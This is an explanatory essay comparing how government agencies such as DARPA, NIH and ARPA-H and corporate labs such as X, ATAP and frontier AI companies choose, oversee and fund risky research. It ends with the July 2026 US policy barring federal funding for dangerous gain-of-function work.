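# Governance of Corporate and Government-Funded Research on Risky Emerging Technologies

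## What the two kinds of research organisation are

Governments and companies both pay for research on technologies that could do serious harm. A university laboratory with a public grant may study what makes a virus spread more easily, and a company may train an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Governance of this research consists of the rules, contracts and institutions that determine which projects go ahead, who checks them for danger, who sees the results and who pays when something goes wrong. These arrangements differ a good deal between publicly and privately funded research, and much of the difference comes from how each kind of organisation works.

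A *government-funded agency* is a public body that pays for research, whether done by its own staff or by outsiders. Its *performers* are the universities, firms and laboratories that do the research it pays for. A *corporate research unit* is a group inside a company, or a company built around such a group, that does advanced research with money from sales or investors.

### Government-funded agencies

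The usual example is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. The Eisenhower administration created it in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its task was to protect the United States from another such shock. DARPA now says its mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise", and counts stealth aircraft, the internet and early investment in mRNA vaccines among its achievements.

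DARPA does almost none of this work itself. Steve Welby, then deputy director of one of its technical offices, told a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) that the agency had no laboratories, test facilities or production lines. Its programme managers propose a programme, write the call for proposals, pick the performers and supervise them. According to Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the agency, a typical programme costs tens of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years, often with several teams trying different solutions to one problem. Once a prototype has shown that an idea can work, DARPA hands it to the armed services or to industry. The people who carry out a risky experiment therefore nearly always work for another organisation, and DARPA controls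 them mainly through the contract.

The programme managers are temporary too. They come from universities, companies and government laboratories, usually for three to five years, and have wide freedom to choose projects. DARPA had 100 of them among a little over 200 government employees, with about a quarter leaving each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress. DARPA believes the turnover brings urgency and new ideas. Critics worry about lost institutional memory, a concern that has some force for dangerous research because a hazard may come to light only after the manager who started the work has left.

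Congress votes DARPA's money every year, and the agency's director reports to a senior official in the Department of War. The department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists its research programmes, goes to the oversight committees with the President's budget, and anyone can read it online. Congress sometimes uses its power over funding, as in 2003, when it restricted spending on Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to search a very large database for signs of terrorist plots, after civil liberties groups and some members of Congress objected. The prospect of a hearing can also be enough to stop a project. The Congressional Research Service recounts that an earlier director, Eberhardt Rechtin, cancelled a "mechanical elephant" meant for the jungles of Vietnam before Congress could look into it.

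Public funding does not guarantee oversight. Project AGILE, a classified ARPA programme, supported American combat in Vietnam and elsewhere for about a decade. According to Windham and Van Atta, the agency's own directors knew little about what AGILE was doing.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sits under the health department. It sends most of its money to universities and hospitals, and panels of outside scientists score their applications. Unlike DARPA, it also runs its own laboratories. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023. Like DARPA, it has programme directors on fixed terms and pays others to do the research. But it sits under the science ministry rather than the military, and Parliament exempted it from the freedom of information law, which lets anyone request records held by public bodies.

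### Corporate research units

The American telephone company AT&T set up Bell Labs, the classic industrial laboratory, in 1925, and physicists there built the first transistor in 1947. AT&T had a regulated monopoly, so telephone bills provided a steady income for research that might take decades to produce useful results. The government also had some control over the use of the inventions, because a 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its patents to other firms.

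In 2010 Google opened Google X, now called X, as a looser kind of research organisation to work on long-shot inventions far from its search business. The self-driving car company Waymo began there. Another Google unit, Advanced Technology and Projects (ATAP), borrowed directly from DARPA. Its founder, Regina Dugan, had just been DARPA's director, and she gave each project about two years. ATAP adopted DARPA's short deadlines but, unlike DARPA, was not overseen by congressional committees.

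Google DeepMind is an AI laboratory inside a large firm. DeepMind started in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a similar laboratory called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) called the AI model Muse Wonder its "first frontier model". The head of a laboratory like this answers to the parent company's chief executive, who answers to a board, which answers to shareholders. At Alphabet, Google's parent, and at Meta, founders hold shares with extra votes, so ordinary shareholders have less say than this chain suggests.

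OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent firm and are built around their research. Both are *frontier AI companies*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Google and Meta are others). OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that business, which has become a public benefit corporation. Delaware introduced this legal form in 2013, and a company that adopts it must name a social good to pursue alongside profit (Fortune, 2025). The intended beneficiaries cannot enforce this promise, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and it gave a separate trust, whose members own no shares, the power to elect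 some of its directors.

People disagree about how far such structures restrain a company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure only after it had made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the change, considers the most important to be that directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. That is a stronger duty than the legal form alone would impose. But the Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* describes the main aim of the restructuring as attracting more private capital, and predicts that selling shares to the public would increase the pressure to make money. This pressure will conflict with the directors' duty only when a safety decision is expensive, and a charter gives little indication of which would prevail.

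### Who funds, who performs and who regulates

Government research and company research both involve three roles, which different organisations can hold. A funder pays for the work, a performer does it, and a regulator has legal power to restrict it whoever is paying. When a university team studies the Ebola virus on a grant from NIH, NIH is the funder and the university is the performer. The regulator is the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program jointly.

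A frontier AI company usually fills the first two roles itself, because it pays for its own research and does it in-house. The regulator, if there is one, is then the only party that has formal power over the work but no stake in its success. In the European Union, that regulator is the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

Agencies attach *funding conditions* to their money, rules that bind a researcher or institution only because it has accepted the grant or contract. These conditions can make a funder look much like a regulator. DARPA can end a contract with a firm that breaks them, but it cannot stop the firm from doing the same experiment at its own expense. Much of DARPA's money goes to industry, so a company may answer to a DARPA programme manager on one project and only to its own executives on a related one.

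### How large each side is

Funding conditions constrain only researchers who need the funder's money, so the relative size of the budgets matters. The table compares DARPA's budget with figures from Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026), Alphabet's later half-year accounts (2026) and Meta's annual results (2026). The US government's fiscal year 2026 ended in September 2026.

| Spending | Period | Billions of dollars | Multiple of DARPA's 2026 budget |
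|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, enacted budget | Fiscal year 2026 | 4.3 | 1 |
| DARPA, budget request | Fiscal year 2027 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Alphabet, research and development | 2025 | 61.1 | 14 |
| Alphabet, research and development | January to June 2026 | 35.3 | 8 |
| Alphabet, operating loss on central activities, mainly shared AI research | 2025 | 16.8 | 4 |
| Meta, research and development | 2025 | 57.4 | 13 |

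At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, Alphabet got through the equivalent of DARPA's annual budget in about 22 days.

The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' research spending, because "research and development" is a broad category in company accounts. At Alphabet it includes the pay of engineers who improve existing products and the depreciation of data centres, and in 2025 it also included most of a $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation at Waymo. The $16.8 billion loss on central activities is probably a better guide to Alphabet's spending on advanced AI research, though it is a loss rather than a research budget and covers some other costs.

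DARPA accounts for a small part of public research. According to the Congressional Research Service, it received 3.3% of the Defense Department's budget for research, development and testing in fiscal year 2021. NIH alone has recently spent well over $40 billion a year. The figures therefore show only that in AI a single firm can fund work on a scale no DARPA programme approaches, without having to accept a public funder's conditions, and not that companies have replaced the state as a funder of science. Few university biologists can fund their work this way.

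### Dual-use research and the people outside the bargain

The phrase "dual-use" has two meanings, and writers on DARPA mostly use the older one. Windham and Van Atta apply it to technologies with both military and civilian uses, such as satellite navigation, and describe how the Clinton administration made a policy of funding them in the 1990s. In discussions of risk, *dual-use research* means research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whether or not the military is involved. A study of the mutations that would let a bird flu virus pass between mammals helps health officials know which strains to watch for, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair them or use them to break into systems.

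Some of the resulting risks fall on people who neither paid for the research nor bought anything that came of it. Someone who buys a faulty phone can return it or switch brands, but someone who catches a virus that escaped from a laboratory across town had no such choice. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. The funder and the performer receive the benefits of the work, such as revenue, scientific credit or military advantage, but bear only part of the possible damage, so they have reason to accept more risk than the people exposed to it would.

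Public funding only partly solves this problem. An elected government has to care about harm to its own citizens in a way that a company's investors do not. But viruses and software cross borders, and people harmed abroad cannot vote in that government's elections. The problem is worse with military agencies, because they often set out to create new dangers for others. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is perhaps the clearest example, because a project funded by one country or company could change rainfall in countries that had no part in the decision.

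### Four points of comparison

Government and corporate research organisations have different missions. DARPA exists to serve national security and NIH to serve health, and neither has to earn a return. A corporate unit must eventually justify its cost to people who want a return. OpenAI's negotiations with two attorneys general show how much legal work it takes for a company to put another purpose first.

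Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about an organisation, whether or not it wants them to. An agency's budget is public unless the work is secret, and freedom of information law usually lets people ask for more. A listed company must make disclosures to investors, and these mainly cover its finances. Alphabet, for example, reports its research spending to the nearest million dollars but combines the cost of its central AI research with other shared expenses. A company without listed shares, such as OpenAI in early 2026, does not have to publish even these figures.

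An organisation that is open about its spending may still keep its findings secret. University researchers generally want to publish because their careers depend on it, though a funder may insist on checking the work first. A company can keep a result as a *trade secret*, commercially valuable information that the law protects for as long as the owner keeps it confidential. For dual-use research, it is not clear whether publication or secrecy is safer. Publishing a method informs people who could defend against it as well as people who would misuse it, while keeping it secret leaves outsiders unable to judge the danger.

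Accountability depends on who can stop an organisation or penalise it. Congress can cut off an agency's funding, as it partly did with Total Information Awareness. A company answers to its board, investors, customers and the courts. Politicians tend to act on waste and scandal, and investors on losses, so an injury to a stranger in another country may not prompt either group to act.

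## How each one chooses what to research

A risky project is easiest to stop before anyone has hired staff or signed contracts for it. At both DARPA and the large technology companies, a few people decide whether to start a project, and they look mainly at whether the idea could work and whether anyone would want the result.

### How a DARPA project begins

Most DARPA projects start with a programme manager who is keen to run them. Office directors may want work on a subject, and the armed services bring problems of their own, but DARPA (2016) says in an account of its methods that nothing happens until a capable manager takes up the idea. The manager can first test it with a "seedling", a small, quick study. In *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, a memoir of his time as a programme manager, Jinendra Ranka says a seedling is meant to move an idea from disbelief to doubt.

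A DARPA programme manager's background can determine where a lot of public money goes. Larry Jackel, in *Program Management at DARPA*, recalls arriving with knowledge of machine learning but no direct experience of robotics. After six months he proposed three programmes, largely about applying machine learning to robots. A later robotics manager, Gill Pratt, had about $290 million to spend over six years.

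George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote a set of questions that DARPA still applies to every proposed programme. Lightly reworded, the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* are:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
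4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams", halfway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Only the fifth question mentions risk, and agencies that use the list tend to read it as the risk that a project will fail. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which is built on DARPA's model, publishes a guide for people who want to run programmes there, *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026). In it, the agency asks for the main reasons a programme might miss its objectives, such as research teams that work badly together or doctors who are slow to adopt the result. It tells candidates to spend 99% of their first one-page application on questions one to four and to answer the fifth very briefly. Someone proposing to make a virus spread more easily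 could answer the fifth question fully by explaining why the experiment might not work.

Jason Matheny saw the gap when he directed IARPA, the equivalent agency for the intelligence services. According to The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?*, he added a question about how a programme might be misperceived or misused, and how to prevent it. ARPA-H adopted this as the tenth and last question in *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), where it also asked whether "bad actors" could exploit the results. Under the fifth question, it told candidates to consider whether dual use could have devastating consequences.

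By August 2026 ARPA-H had removed both passages from the guide, along with a ninth question about equal access to treatments. It gave no reason in the guide. The Trump administration's opposition to equity programmes might explain why ARPA-H dropped the ninth question, but the removal of the misuse question is harder to explain. Misuse may still come up later. Bob Douglass, a former DARPA manager, told The Learning Agency that the Heilmeier questions are only a first filter, and that leaders can consider law, ethics and safety afterwards. But candidates at ARPA-H no longer have to think about misuse while their idea is still easy to change.

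A dispute over a DARPA programme called Insect Allies suggests why the timing matters. The programme used insects to carry engineered viruses to crops, in order to protect American harvests from attack, disease and drought. In 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers argued in the journal *Science* that other countries might see it as an effort to develop a biological weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA replied that it was not funding any release outside secure greenhouses. That reply addressed the risk of an accident during the research, but the critics were mostly worried about what someone could do with the finished method.

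### Who approves the idea, and who gets the money

Programme managers present their plans first to their own technical office and then to an agency-wide "tech council", often revising them for months. According to the Congressional Research Service, the office director and the agency's director must both agree to support a project or to end one. DARPA says its director and deputy director always make the final decision themselves, because a committee vote tends to favour the proposal nobody dislikes.

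The two levels are less independent than they sound. Jackel remembers office directors coaching managers before they went to the agency's director, so the first person to judge a proposal had often helped write it. The culture also favours boldness. One office director, Stefanie Tompkins, advised colleagues who were undecided about a project to choose the riskier option. She was talking about technical risk, and DARPA can point to good results from taking it. The agency once funded a "crazy" plan to make vehicle armour five times better at surviving roadside bombs, against the advice of its outside experts, and the improvement was tenfold.

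After approval, the manager publishes a call for proposals, which sets out the goal and how DARPA will measure progress. Ranka says it takes about six months to get from the director's approval to the start of technical work, though his estimates for the separate stages add up to closer to eight. In Jackel's time, a call typically drew five to ten times as many proposals as the agency could fund. He and a handful of other government employees ranked them, and the director funded proposals from the top of the list until the money ran out. University scientists had no vote, unlike at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic science.

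In the 1960s and 1970s, before DARPA advertised its work in this way, a manager might telephone a researcher he knew, and the proposal that followed was more or less approved before it arrived. The Good Science Project, quoting a history of the agency's computing research, attributes the end of this practice partly to the Competition in Contracting Act, a 1984 law on government purchasing. The public call is fairer to rival researchers. It is also usually outsiders' first chance to learn what DARPA wants to build, but by then the agency's leaders have already agreed to pay for it.

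### Milestones, cancellation and transfer

Programme managers set milestones before a programme starts, and the agency uses them to decide whether to keep funding it. Between milestones, the agency leaves the managers largely alone. Jackel, a programme manager, had to report to senior management on each programme only about once a year.

DARPA is unusually willing to stop projects. Its ALASA programme tried to launch small satellites from an aircraft, using a new fuel that was meant to make the rocket simpler and cheaper. Tests showed that the fuel was dangerously unstable, and DARPA stopped developing the rocket at the end of 2015. By then, private companies were finding cheaper ways to reach orbit, which made the decision easier.

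The public may hear about a cancellation late and by accident. In 2020 DARPA began work on a nuclear-powered spacecraft called "Reactor on a Rocket", or ROAR. Agency scientists later decided that the name might attract unwelcome attention, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025), and the project became DRACO. NASA joined in 2023, and the two agencies hoped to test the engine in space as early as 2027. The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power* recounts that news of DARPA's withdrawal came at the end of May 2025, in a NASA budget request.

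Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, then explained that launches had become so cheap that a more efficient engine no longer justified its development cost. He added that the agency had probably underestimated "the risks and the challenges of launching a reactor" at the start. It is unclear whether he meant danger to the public or delay and expense, but either would have belonged in an answer to Heilmeier's fifth question. DARPA's web page *Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations* now describes the programme as "complete".

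A project that works still needs someone to adopt it. One manager, Jeff Rogers, believed that soldiers exposed to roadside bombs should wear sensors that measured blast pressure. When he described his design to special forces troops, they told him they would never wear it. The talks led to a small bubble-shaped sensor, and American forces were soon using 10,000 of them. Ranka estimates, however, that only five or ten programmes in a hundred meet their goals and pass to a user.

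One reason is that DARPA's budget pays for early research and demonstrations, while the military services must pay for the long development that follows and may not want to. The Air Force tried repeatedly to stop DARPA's work on stealth aircraft in the 1970s, until the secretary of defense intervened. The need for a willing user rules out some projects, but the test is usefulness to the armed forces, and a dangerous technology may be very useful to them.

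### Where Congress enters

Congress has no formal part in choosing individual projects, but it votes on funding once a year. DARPA shares an account with 19 other defence organisations, and the budget divides its funds into "program elements" by type of work, from basic research to advanced technology. A single element can cover many projects, so lawmakers usually approve areas of research rather than individual projects. The Pentagon also publishes justification books that describe particular unclassified programmes, so congressional aides and journalists can object to specific ones.

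Lawmakers can steer DARPA without writing their instructions into law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, an official explanation of that year's defence spending, states that instructions in the House and Senate committee reports "should be complied with". An agency that ignores such an instruction has to ask the same committees for money the following year. Congress has given up other means of control, however. In 2015 it repealed a requirement that DARPA send it a strategic plan every two years, covering the agency's long-term goals and the programmes meant to reach them.

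The annual vote works best for restraining projects that are already controversial. The committees see a plan only after DARPA's leaders have adopted it, and a programme that attracts no attention will probably get its money.

### How a company chooses

Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel led DARPA from 2009 to 2012 and then moved to the phone maker Motorola Mobility, which Google had just bought. In *"Special Forces" Innovation*, a 2013 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, they write that managers at most companies plan research by drawing up a road map, often three to five years long, of what customers will want and how existing technology should improve. Some companies also let their business units select and pay for the more adventurous work, but those units seldom choose anything that might threaten their own products.

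Google set up X partly to escape this problem. Its head, Astro Teller, has said that a project there needs a huge problem, a radical solution and a technology that might make the solution possible. The radical solution corresponds to Heilmeier's third question and the huge problem to his fourth. X also sets "exams". A team working on Foghorn, a plan to make fuel from seawater, decided that within five years the fuel had to cost no more than the equivalent of $5 per gallon of petrol. The chemistry worked, but the team could see no way to reach that price, and X closed the project in 2016. Teller said in a talk that year that X pays bonuses to teams that end their own projects. Few public agencies can give staff as strong a reason to report bad news.

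Loon, a network of high-altitude balloons that provided internet access, got much further. X began work on it in 2011, and Alphabet made it a separate company in 2018. Its balloons connected people in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, and in 2020 it started a commercial service in Kenya. Alphabet closed it in January 2021 because it could not get the costs low enough for a lasting business. DARPA also dropped DRACO because of its cost, but it weighed that cost against the engine's military value. Loon had to cover its costs in a market where many of the people it was meant to help had little money.

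Computing power is often the scarce resource at a frontier AI company, and executives can advance or stall a line of research by how much they allot to it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team studying how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Anyone can look up how much money Congress has voted for a programme, because the sum is written into law. OpenAI's promise was also public, but outsiders learned what happened to it only because people who knew talked to a reporter.

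### What Dugan took from DARPA

Dugan and Gabriel led DARPA and then, within a few years, ATAP, the group they founded at Motorola. Their move is about as close as one can get to a controlled comparison of the two organisations. Google kept ATAP when it sold Motorola's phone business to Lenovo in 2014. Dugan and Gabriel say they set out to copy three elements of the DARPA model: ambitious goals with a practical use, temporary teams, and independence in choosing projects.

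ATAP copied both the short projects and the practice of contracting outside organisations to do much of the work. In one case it brought together 40 computer-vision specialists from 30 organisations in five countries, who solved the main technical problem in under six months. In its first 14 months ATAP, with fewer than 40 staff, started eight projects involving more than 120 companies.

| | DARPA | ATAP under Dugan |
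|---|---|---|
| Longest project | About five years | Two years |
| Who does the research | Outside performers | Mostly outside performers |
| Who approves projects | Agency leaders | The group's leaders, with freedom from the parent company |
| Where the money comes from | Annual vote in Congress | Parent company |
| Published budget | Yes, except for secret work | None |
| Duty to invite competing proposals | Set by federal law, with exceptions | None in law |
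| Outside audit of how it runs projects | Government Accountability Office, with public reports | None that is public |

The controls in the lower half of the table did not carry over when Dugan moved from DARPA to industry, because Congress, federal purchasing law and the government's auditors impose them on the agency from outside. A company that copies DARPA's internal methods therefore gets the agency's freedom without those controls. Dugan and Gabriel go further by recommending that a parent company give its research group a budget for several years and let the group choose its own projects, while DARPA has to defend its budget every year.

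DARPA had itself dropped some of these controls. Since 1989 Congress has allowed it to use "other transactions", agreements free of most purchasing rules, so that it can work with firms that would otherwise avoid the government. ATAP extended this approach by writing a short confidentiality agreement that a start-up could sign in less than a day, where the usual process took weeks or months. This speed does no harm in phone research, but in research on a dangerous pathogen or a powerful AI model, some of the weeks saved might have been the only time a lawyer or safety officer looked at the plan.

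ATAP's independence also proved less secure than DARPA's. Its best-known project, Ara, was a phone with swappable parts. Dugan left for Facebook in April 2016, and in May Google announced it would sell the phone the following year. By September Google had dropped Ara while bringing its hardware projects together, according to Reuters. A government would have found it harder to end a promised programme so quickly, although the DRACO case suggests it might not have been much more open about the decision.

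### Do agencies serve the public and companies serve profit?

The usual contrast between government research for public benefit and corporate research for profit is partly true. DARPA can spend years on an idea that would never earn money, and X gave up on Loon when the service was already helping people. But DARPA's public purpose is narrow. Ranka writes that its work may have civilian uses but is always tied to defence.

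Secrecy weakens the claim further, because the public cannot judge whether hidden work serves them. Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the $343.7 billion in the Department of War's research request for fiscal year 2027, about 17%. Some named entries also reveal little, such as "WALKOFF" ($227 million) and "Regarding Trench" ($30 million). Neither belongs to DARPA, but DARPA's programmes pass through the same budget system.

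Political pressure also affects the agenda. When Dugan and Gabriel arrived at DARPA, they found that it had spent the previous decade changing how it funded researchers because it wanted to contribute more directly to the wars of the time. Within a year, they had moved large sums from space and big weapons systems into cybersecurity, synthetic biology and advanced manufacturing. This may well have been the right choice, but two appointed officials made it, and voters had at most a distant say.

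Companies do some research of great public value. Google DeepMind used its AlphaFold system to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins and made them free to everyone in 2022, which has saved biologists an enormous amount of laboratory work. The project also brought the company prestige and recruits, and Alphabet had already started a drug-discovery business based on it. A better test of a company's stated mission is a project where the public benefit conflicts with the company's interest. OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI was such a project, and the company did not give it the computing power it had promised.

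Competition makes such cases more common. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved research teams onto AI products, the *New York Times* reported. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had warned of a race that would leave no time for safety. It promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values came close to human-level AI first. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, so the promise constrains its choice of research very little. Military agencies compete too, and the United States created DARPA because it feared a rival's technology.

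A project can have a clear military use or a clear commercial return without anyone having asked what it might do to outsiders.

### How industry has changed the questions in AI research

Companies' research choices matter more in AI than in most sciences because companies do so much of the research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, and the share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* covers a broader category, "notable" models, and attributes nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry, up from about 60% in 2023.

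*A narrowing of AI research?* (Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compared the topics of company and university papers. Company researchers worked on a narrower range of subjects and concentrated on deep learning, the family of methods that needs the most data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, on the social and ethical effects of AI, and on uses such as health. Their papers were also more influential, so their preferences may have spread to universities.

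It is hard to say how much of this narrowing companies caused. Deep learning began to produce much better results than its rivals around 2012, so university researchers had good reason to adopt it regardless of who funded them. Academics also did not show much more interest in harm than companies did. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two major conferences and found that 15% connected their work to a social need and 1% discussed possible negative effects. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19, but papers already neglected these topics when universities dominated the sample.

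In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and testing them before release. Problems that appear in use, such as bias, received less attention, and little research covered persuasive or addictive features, misinformation, or mistakes in medicine and finance.

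Some of this division of labour is sensible. The companies have the largest models, and a university often cannot study how such a model behaves during training. But outsiders could do much of the research on products in use if the companies shared their data. A company has much more reason to learn whether its next model will follow instructions than to publish a finding that its current product is addictive. DARPA or another public funder could pay for research on products in use, but the researchers would still need records that only the companies hold.

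## Safety rules that apply only to government-funded research

The United States controls much of its riskiest biological research through conditions on federal funding instead of laws that bind everyone. As a result, a laboratory that takes no federal money can often run an experiment that the government refuses to fund.

### Why governments regulate through grants

The main attraction of these rules is that governments can introduce them quickly. Congress may need years to pass a law against a type of experiment, while a funding agency can change the terms of its grants by publishing a notice. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on risky biological research. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and intended to suspend funding for work already under way.

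Funding conditions can also cover technical details that legislators would rather avoid, and researchers agree to them when they accept the money. NIH has overseen genetic engineering through such conditions for nearly 50 years. Its guidelines are a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026) and require universities to run committees that check experiments for safety.

An agency enforces a grant condition mainly by threatening to withhold money. It can suspend a grant, end it, or refuse to fund the researcher again. A university with hundreds of federal grants has a lot to lose, so it will usually police its own staff. A grantee that lies about compliance can also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times what the fraud cost it.

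These rules do not apply to a laboratory that never applied for a grant, but a statute can. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, covers private as well as public laboratories, but only if they handle pathogens and toxins on its list. British law is broader. Any organisation that genetically modifies microbes, however it is funded, must assess the risks and notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, and it needs the regulator's consent for the more dangerous classes of work.

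Funding conditions are also easy to replace. The rules the White House issued in July 2026 replaced a 2024 policy, which had replaced documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The ban covers research that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, here lightly reworded:

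1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the protection a vaccine gives;
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

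Research with one of these outcomes qualifies only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or serious damage to farming or trade.

Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on what the research might lead to. A good argument for the change is that nobody can list a pathogen that does not exist yet. The first outcome, for instance, includes creating "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which some scientists fear could threaten all natural life.

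The policy also has a less restricted category, called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, for projects in which relevant experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the outcomes and the possibility of serious harm to society. Agencies can fund such work only after an outside body has reviewed it to make sure it is not prohibited. The policy separately bars funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad.

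### From the application to the audit

A researcher applying for federal life-science money must first decide whether the project falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher must analyse its risks and benefits before submitting the application, together with an *institutional review entity*, a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise. Panel members can be the researcher's colleagues but may not have a conflict of interest with the project. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.

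The funding agency checks the researcher's answer and can identify a risky project that the researcher did not. If it is seriously considering a project in the "potential" category, it asks the researcher and the panel for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming prohibited. It sends these to a single independent review body that serves the whole government. The body's members are officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It should respond within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days if the project concerns a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision after receiving the body's recommendation.

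After the work begins, the university's panel reviews it at least once a year. A researcher who realises that the project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

All this depends heavily on the researcher's first answer. If the researcher answers "no" and the agency agrees, the independent body will not normally review the case. The body may therefore audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the audits could be a weak deterrent if the body is short of staff.

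The penalties are severe by the standards of research funding. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as the whole university's. Agencies must also state in every award that compliance is material to payment, which makes a False Claims Act case easier to bring. This requirement covers even the flexible "other transactions" that DARPA uses.

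### When the rules take effect

Accounts of the timetable differ, partly because the policy sets two deadlines for much the same task. Its first section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance on how they will apply the rules (until 16 January 2027, counting from 20 July), and its fourth section gives them 120 days (until 17 November 2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses the shorter period, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the implementation date.

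It is unclear whether every agency met the November date. The independent review body was due by 18 October, but universities have until mid-January to set up their panels, and a project in the "potential" category cannot reach an agency until its university has a panel. The full system will therefore probably not be in place until January.

The 2025 executive order led to the suspension of 40 projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy. In its July notice, NIH said the projects would stay paused until both its own guidance and the review arrangements were in place, so the delay keeps scientists from resuming their work.

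### One experiment with three sources of money

Suppose a team wants to alter the surface protein of a mild animal virus to test antibodies against it. The aim is harmless and the virus is not on any official list, but the change might let the virus infect human cells, which would count as a change of host.

If the team works at a university and wants a federal grant, it must go through every step above. It will probably wait months for an answer and may have to redesign the experiment.

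If a private foundation pays for the same experiment at the same university, the university must still evaluate it against the seven outcomes, because that duty covers all life-science research at any institution that takes federal life-science money. The university must also report such projects to its main federal funder in the field, but only once a year, so the report may well arrive after the experiment is over. The independent body does not review the plan, and the government only "strongly encourages" the university to prevent or stop dangerous work that is not federally funded.

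A company without federal money has no duty to evaluate the experiment or report it. The policy encourages it to adopt equivalent checks and warns that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility" for federal funding and contracts, but this gives a company that wants neither no reason to comply.

| | University, federal grant | Same university, private money | Company, no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
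| Duty to check for the seven outcomes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Federal review before work starts | Agency, then independent body | None | None |
| Duty to report | Before funding, and within 24 hours if the work may be prohibited | Once a year | None |
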